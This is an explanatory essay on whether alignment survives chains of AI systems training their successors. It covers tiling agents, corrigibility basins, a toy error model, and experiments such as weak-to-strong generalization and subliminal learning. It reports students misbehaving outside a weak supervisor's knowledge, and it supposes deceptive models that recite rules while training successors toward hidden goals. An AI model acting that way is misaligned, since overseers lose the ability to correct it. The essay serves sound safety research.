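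An agent can use a stronger theory to prove that a weaker one is sound. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the assumption that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, let *T*₂ add the same assumption about *T*₁, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₅ can approve a successor that uses *T*₄, which can approve one that uses *T*₃. After five generations, the successor uses *T*₀ and can't approve another successor of this kind.

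All the agents in this chain have exactly the same goal, so the obstacle is the limit on what an agent can prove about its successor, not misaligned objectives. An agent that didn't require a proof could build the same successor, and that successor might be perfectly good.

### Ways around the obstacle

One proposal, parametric polymorphism, replaces the fixed index with an unknown number κ. If the theory proves a claim about κ, and κ is above zero, the agent may conclude the same claim about κ − 1. Parent and successor can then use the same written theory. A participant in the discussion of *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* thought that a chain of these agents was still effectively finite, because some later agent would discover that κ had run out. The reply was that no agent ever discovers anything about κ, and that agents of this kind can always approve others like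 themselves. According to the same reply, researchers first found tiling agents that accept any good enough action, then agents that improve on a fallback plan. Neither kind looks for the best available action.

James Payor's *working through a small tiling result* (2025) starts with a program that accepts successors it can prove safe but fails to prove itself safe. Payor changes the rule to require a proof that a safety proof will exist, instead of a proof of safety. Anyone who trusts the proof system can then conclude that the successor is safe. The program generally can't draw that conclusion itself, but the new rule doesn't require it to.

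In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), Demski described tiling as the study of when one mind can trust another. He told a reader there that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach, which relies on proofs, because results about probabilities seemed strong enough and had "much less suspicious-looking solutions". Stuart Armstrong had noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he had not shown that any probabilistic agent tiles.

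*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives some first results. Under its definition, one agent trusts another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the other. The two agents can be the same agent at different times, an AI and its successor, or a human and an AI.

Demski and colleagues study agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it is in. In UDT 1.1, the agent chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. If payoffs depend only on its outward behavior, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could have chosen the modified behavior to begin with. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation determines every response, so no agent ever has to trust another. They want results that respect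 what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle, that an agent must be able to trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict in detail.

UDT 1.0 chooses one response at a time, which raises the question of trust and creates a coordination problem. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button on two occasions and can't remember the first when it reaches the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self will press red with probability *q*, red is worth 5*q* and green is worth 10(1 − *q*), so it presses red whenever *q* is above two-thirds. An agent that chooses this way would have a reason to rewrite itself.

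The main theorem in *Understanding Trust* assumes such problems away. The agent knows that it will follow the same decision rule later, without knowing what the rule will recommend. Under several further assumptions, no self-modifying action *a*<sub>m</sub> has a higher expected utility than the best ordinary action:

$$\mathbb{E}(u \mid a_m) \le \max_a \mathbb{E}(u \mid a)$$

One of those assumptions is very strong. It requires the agent's estimate of how well its later choice will turn out to be at least as high as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption by allowing an error of up to ε in the estimate. A self-modification can then look better than the best ordinary action by at most ε, and the agent has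 to reduce ε by learning. The error limit applies to a single decision, so the result does not show how errors behave over many generations.

Another assumption, which matters more for chains of AI systems, is that each self-modification changes only one response and does not force further self-modifications. This excludes an agent that builds another agent capable of building more. Demski and colleagues expect that researchers can loosen the restriction but not remove it, since a learning agent never sees the full consequences of a permanent change.

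The theorem also assumes that self-modifications always work, but a training run may produce something its author did not intend. According to *understanding trust project update*, Demski's 2025 paper *Communication & Trust* instead assumes that every action has some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. He calls this an incremental improvement.

Abram Demski's most recent work concerns logical inductors, idealized reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical claims they have not yet had time to prove. *Abram Demski*, a profile from the research mentoring program MATS, describes one inductor that represents human scientific and philosophical progress and another that represents AI progress. The question is when the first should trust the second. In *what comes with cheap math* (2026), Demski released candidate results that he and Anson Berns had developed mostly with the AI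 model Claude Opus 4.8. Claude checked the proofs in Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. Demski had not yet read the Lean proofs, and he had already caught several big gaps between Claude's claims and what Lean had verified. He describes the approach as "an outer-alignment scheme only", so even if the results hold up, they leave open whether a trained successor has the objective its trainer intended.

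A tiling theorem, moreover, is about keeping properties, whether they are good or bad.

### The basin of attraction

In 2017, Christiano argued that a chain of AI systems could correct its own mistakes. He used "corrigible" broadly, for an AI that helps its overseer stay informed, stay in control and fix whatever is wrong with it. Even if such an AI is slightly wrong about what its overseer wants, it can still work out that the overseer would prefer a successor with the right idea to one that copies the mistake. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* quotes his conclusion that a corrigible agent "prefers to build other agents that share the overseer's preferences", even if its own preferences are slightly off.

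If each AI system trains its successor to aim at what the overseer wants, later systems come closer to that target, as a ball released anywhere inside a bowl rolls towards the bottom. Christiano called this region of starting points a broad basin of attraction. Developers would only have to get the first system somewhere inside it, not exactly right. The mechanism depends on each successor aiming directly at what the overseer wants, not at what the system that trained it wants.

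*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* connects the idea of a corrigibility basin to ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, find a problem, understand it and fix it. An AI that is not corrigible has reasons to interfere with this process, but corrigibility does not guarantee that the process succeeds. People still have to notice and understand the problem, so if neither they nor the AI can see a mistake, nothing corrects it as one AI trains the next.

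Critics have also doubted that corrigibility is stable while an AI learns and reflects. One imagined an AI that resolves to always help its overseer unless the overseer tries to hurt a friend. The exception seems harmless because the AI doesn't expect it to matter, but it means the AI is no longer corrigible. The critic admitted that this was a made-up story about a humanlike AI, but said the argument for the basin of corrigibility seemed to rest on one too.

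The basin could also be wide in some directions and narrow in others. Another commenter compared corrigibility to a space probe that engineers can reprogram only by radio. They can switch the probe between many programming languages and back, but if they upload instructions that stop it from receiving signals, they can't correct anything afterwards. By this analogy, an overseer could still correct a successor that misunderstands the overseer's taste in fruit, but not one that has stopped taking corrections.

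As an example of correction, Christiano said that if he suspected an AI of trying to change his beliefs, he could ask what it was trying to achieve in the conversation. If the AI had merely misunderstood him, it would answer honestly and he could tell it to stop. Lying would be a much more brazen failure of corrigibility. This is a good reply for honest misunderstandings if the AI can report its own aims accurately, but it doesn't help with a deceptive system, because such a system was never in the basin of corrigibility.

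Max Harms proposes training models with corrigibility as their only goal, because other goals can give a model reasons to resist correction. Hardly anyone has tested this idea directly. According to Robert Wiblin's interview with Harms, essentially no experiments had followed the proposal.

### When errors shrink or grow

A toy model makes the disagreement more precise. Let *e*<sub>n</sub> be how far the *n*th system's objective is from O0, in arbitrary units, and suppose that

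$$e_{n+1} = c\,e_n + 0.05$$

Here *c* is the share of a system's error that reaches its successor, and each training run adds a new error of 0.05. If the first system is perfectly aligned (*e*₀ = 0), the errors are as follows.

| Links | *c* = 0.5 (errors shrink) | *c* = 1 (errors carry over) | *c* = 1.2 (errors grow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.097 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
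| 10 | 0.100 | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 9.33 |

Christiano's basin corresponds to a *c* below 1. The error still does not vanish, because each link adds more, and it settles at 0.05/(1 − *c*). That is 0.1 if *c* is 0.5 and 1.0 if *c* is 0.95. The last system can therefore be badly misaligned even if a basin exists.

When *c* is 1, the errors add up, as distances between objectives can in the worst case. Perfect tiling also has *c* equal to 1 but adds no new error, so if the first system has an error of 0.3, every later one does too. The formula doesn't represent the Löbian obstacle, because that obstacle limits how many successors an agent can approve, not how good they are.

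*c* can exceed 1 if a system's mistakes also impair its judgment of successors. A model with slightly wrong values might use those values to select training data, reject successors that disagree with it, and keep those that go further in the same direction.

The three columns are hard to tell apart after one or two links, so an experiment with a single teacher and a single student would provide little evidence about which one applies.

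The model also treats *c* as constant, but a basin has an edge, beyond which *c* can exceed 1. Suppose *c* is 0.5 for errors up to 0.2 and 1.2 for larger ones. The error settles near 0.1. If one training run then goes wrong and adds 0.2 instead of 0.05, the error jumps to 0.25, and the next two systems have errors of 0.35 and 0.47. A single bad training run can push the chain out of the basin, so average performance across runs is a poor guide to whether a long chain is safe.

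### Chains of trained models

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early experiment on a real chain, which they reported in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger student, as humans may one day have to. They trained a small model on a task, used its answers, errors included, to train a larger one, and compared the result with a large model trained on correct answers. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

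$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{supervisor's score}}{\text{large model's best score} - \text{supervisor's score}}$$

On chess puzzles, where the model had to predict the best first move, students only slightly larger than their supervisor could recover over 40 percent of the gap, but much larger students recovered very little. The researchers therefore trained in smaller steps, using two intermediate models between the weakest and the strongest. Accuracy stopped improving as students grew under direct training, but kept rising with the intermediate models. In preliminary tests, the same method helped only slightly on language tasks and did not help predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

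Small steps can help, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose the weakest model scores 40 percent and the three larger ones could score 50, 60 and 70 with correct training. If one big step from the weakest model to the largest recovers a tenth of the gap, the largest scores 43. If each small step recovers 40 percent of its gap, the three models score 44, 50.4 and about 58.2. They fall short of their potential by 6, 9.6 and about 11.8 points, and each shortfall is 0.6 times the previous one plus 6. This matches the toy model with *c* equal to 1 − PGR. With more steps of the same size, the shortfall would level off at 15 points.

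In this experiment, *c* can be below 1 because pre-training has already taught the student things about chess that its supervisor doesn't know, so it need not copy every mistake. An inner learner with no independent information about O0 would lack that advantage. The experiment also measured correct answers, not goals. It is encouraging that a student can know a good move when its supervisor doesn't, but this doesn't show that a student would adopt better goals than its supervisor's.

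*Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang et al., 2024) gave strong students conflicting objectives, and so a reason to misbehave. It found that they could behave well within the weak supervisor's knowledge while misbehaving outside it. The effect tended to grow with the gap in ability. Adding an intermediate model reduced it somewhat, which supports keeping the gap between levels small but falls well short of guaranteeing that alignment carries through.

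*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) found that a teacher can also pass on traits that nobody is trying to teach. The researchers prompted a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed everything except numbers from the output, then trained a student, a copy of the original model, on the remaining numbers. The student named the owl as its favorite animal over 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent. In another version, the teacher was a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure computer code, and the researchers also filtered out numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10 percent of open-ended questions, while the original model gave none.

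The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the two start from the same parameters, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs will not move the student away from the teacher. The data therefore doesn't need to contain a hidden message that a reader could find.

Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. Its evidence comes from open models, because OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes the models on which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably. Cloud and colleagues also reported a similar effect in a small image classifier trained without LoRA, so the paper's title may be too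 broad. If LoRA explains the results in language models, developers might prevent the transfer by changing the training method.

These experiments show that a misaligned teacher's data can make a student misaligned, even when the teacher doesn't intend it and its task has nothing to do with values. But none of the students trained students of their own, so the experiments didn't test whether the misalignment would fade, persist or grow over ten generations.

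### What developers tell models that train models

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that sets out how its models should think and behave, including what Claude should aim for when it helps develop other models. Anthropic wants Claude to shape those models only in directions that fit its instructions and the background intentions of its principals, the people and organizations it acts for. Claude should not steer them towards its own view of what training should target, or towards preserving its own traits. If Claude has doubts about a request for training data, it may refuse or ask questions, but it may not secretly corrupt the data.

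The 2025 text of OpenAI's Model Spec sets a more general rule that a model should pursue only goals that follow from its instructions and should not adopt others, such as self-preservation, as ends in themselves. A model that trained successors to share its own preferences would break this rule too.

Both companies therefore ask each system to train its successor toward the principals' intentions rather than toward its own values. Suppose that a model's values are 0.3 away from what its principals want, that it misreads their intentions by only 0.05, and that each round of training adds another 0.05. If each system trains its successor to share its own values, the first successor's error is 0.35 and the second's is 0.40. If each system instead aims at the principals' intentions and reads them equally well, every successor's error is 0.10.

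Under the policy, a model with good values that serves a careless or malicious developer would help build a careless or malicious successor unless it refused. Anthropic allows its models to refuse, which reduces this risk. The argument for accepting the remaining risk is that people can check their own instructions far more easily than they can check a model's values.

The model also learns an instruction of this kind through training, so the instruction can fail in the same way as any other objective. A deceptive model could recite the rule and still train successors to share its real goal. Even an obedient model might pass on its traits by accident if it generates the training data for a copy of itself. Starting the successor from a different base model would probably reduce the risk of accidental transfer, given what Cloud and colleagues found, but it would not reduce the risk of deliberate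 transfer.
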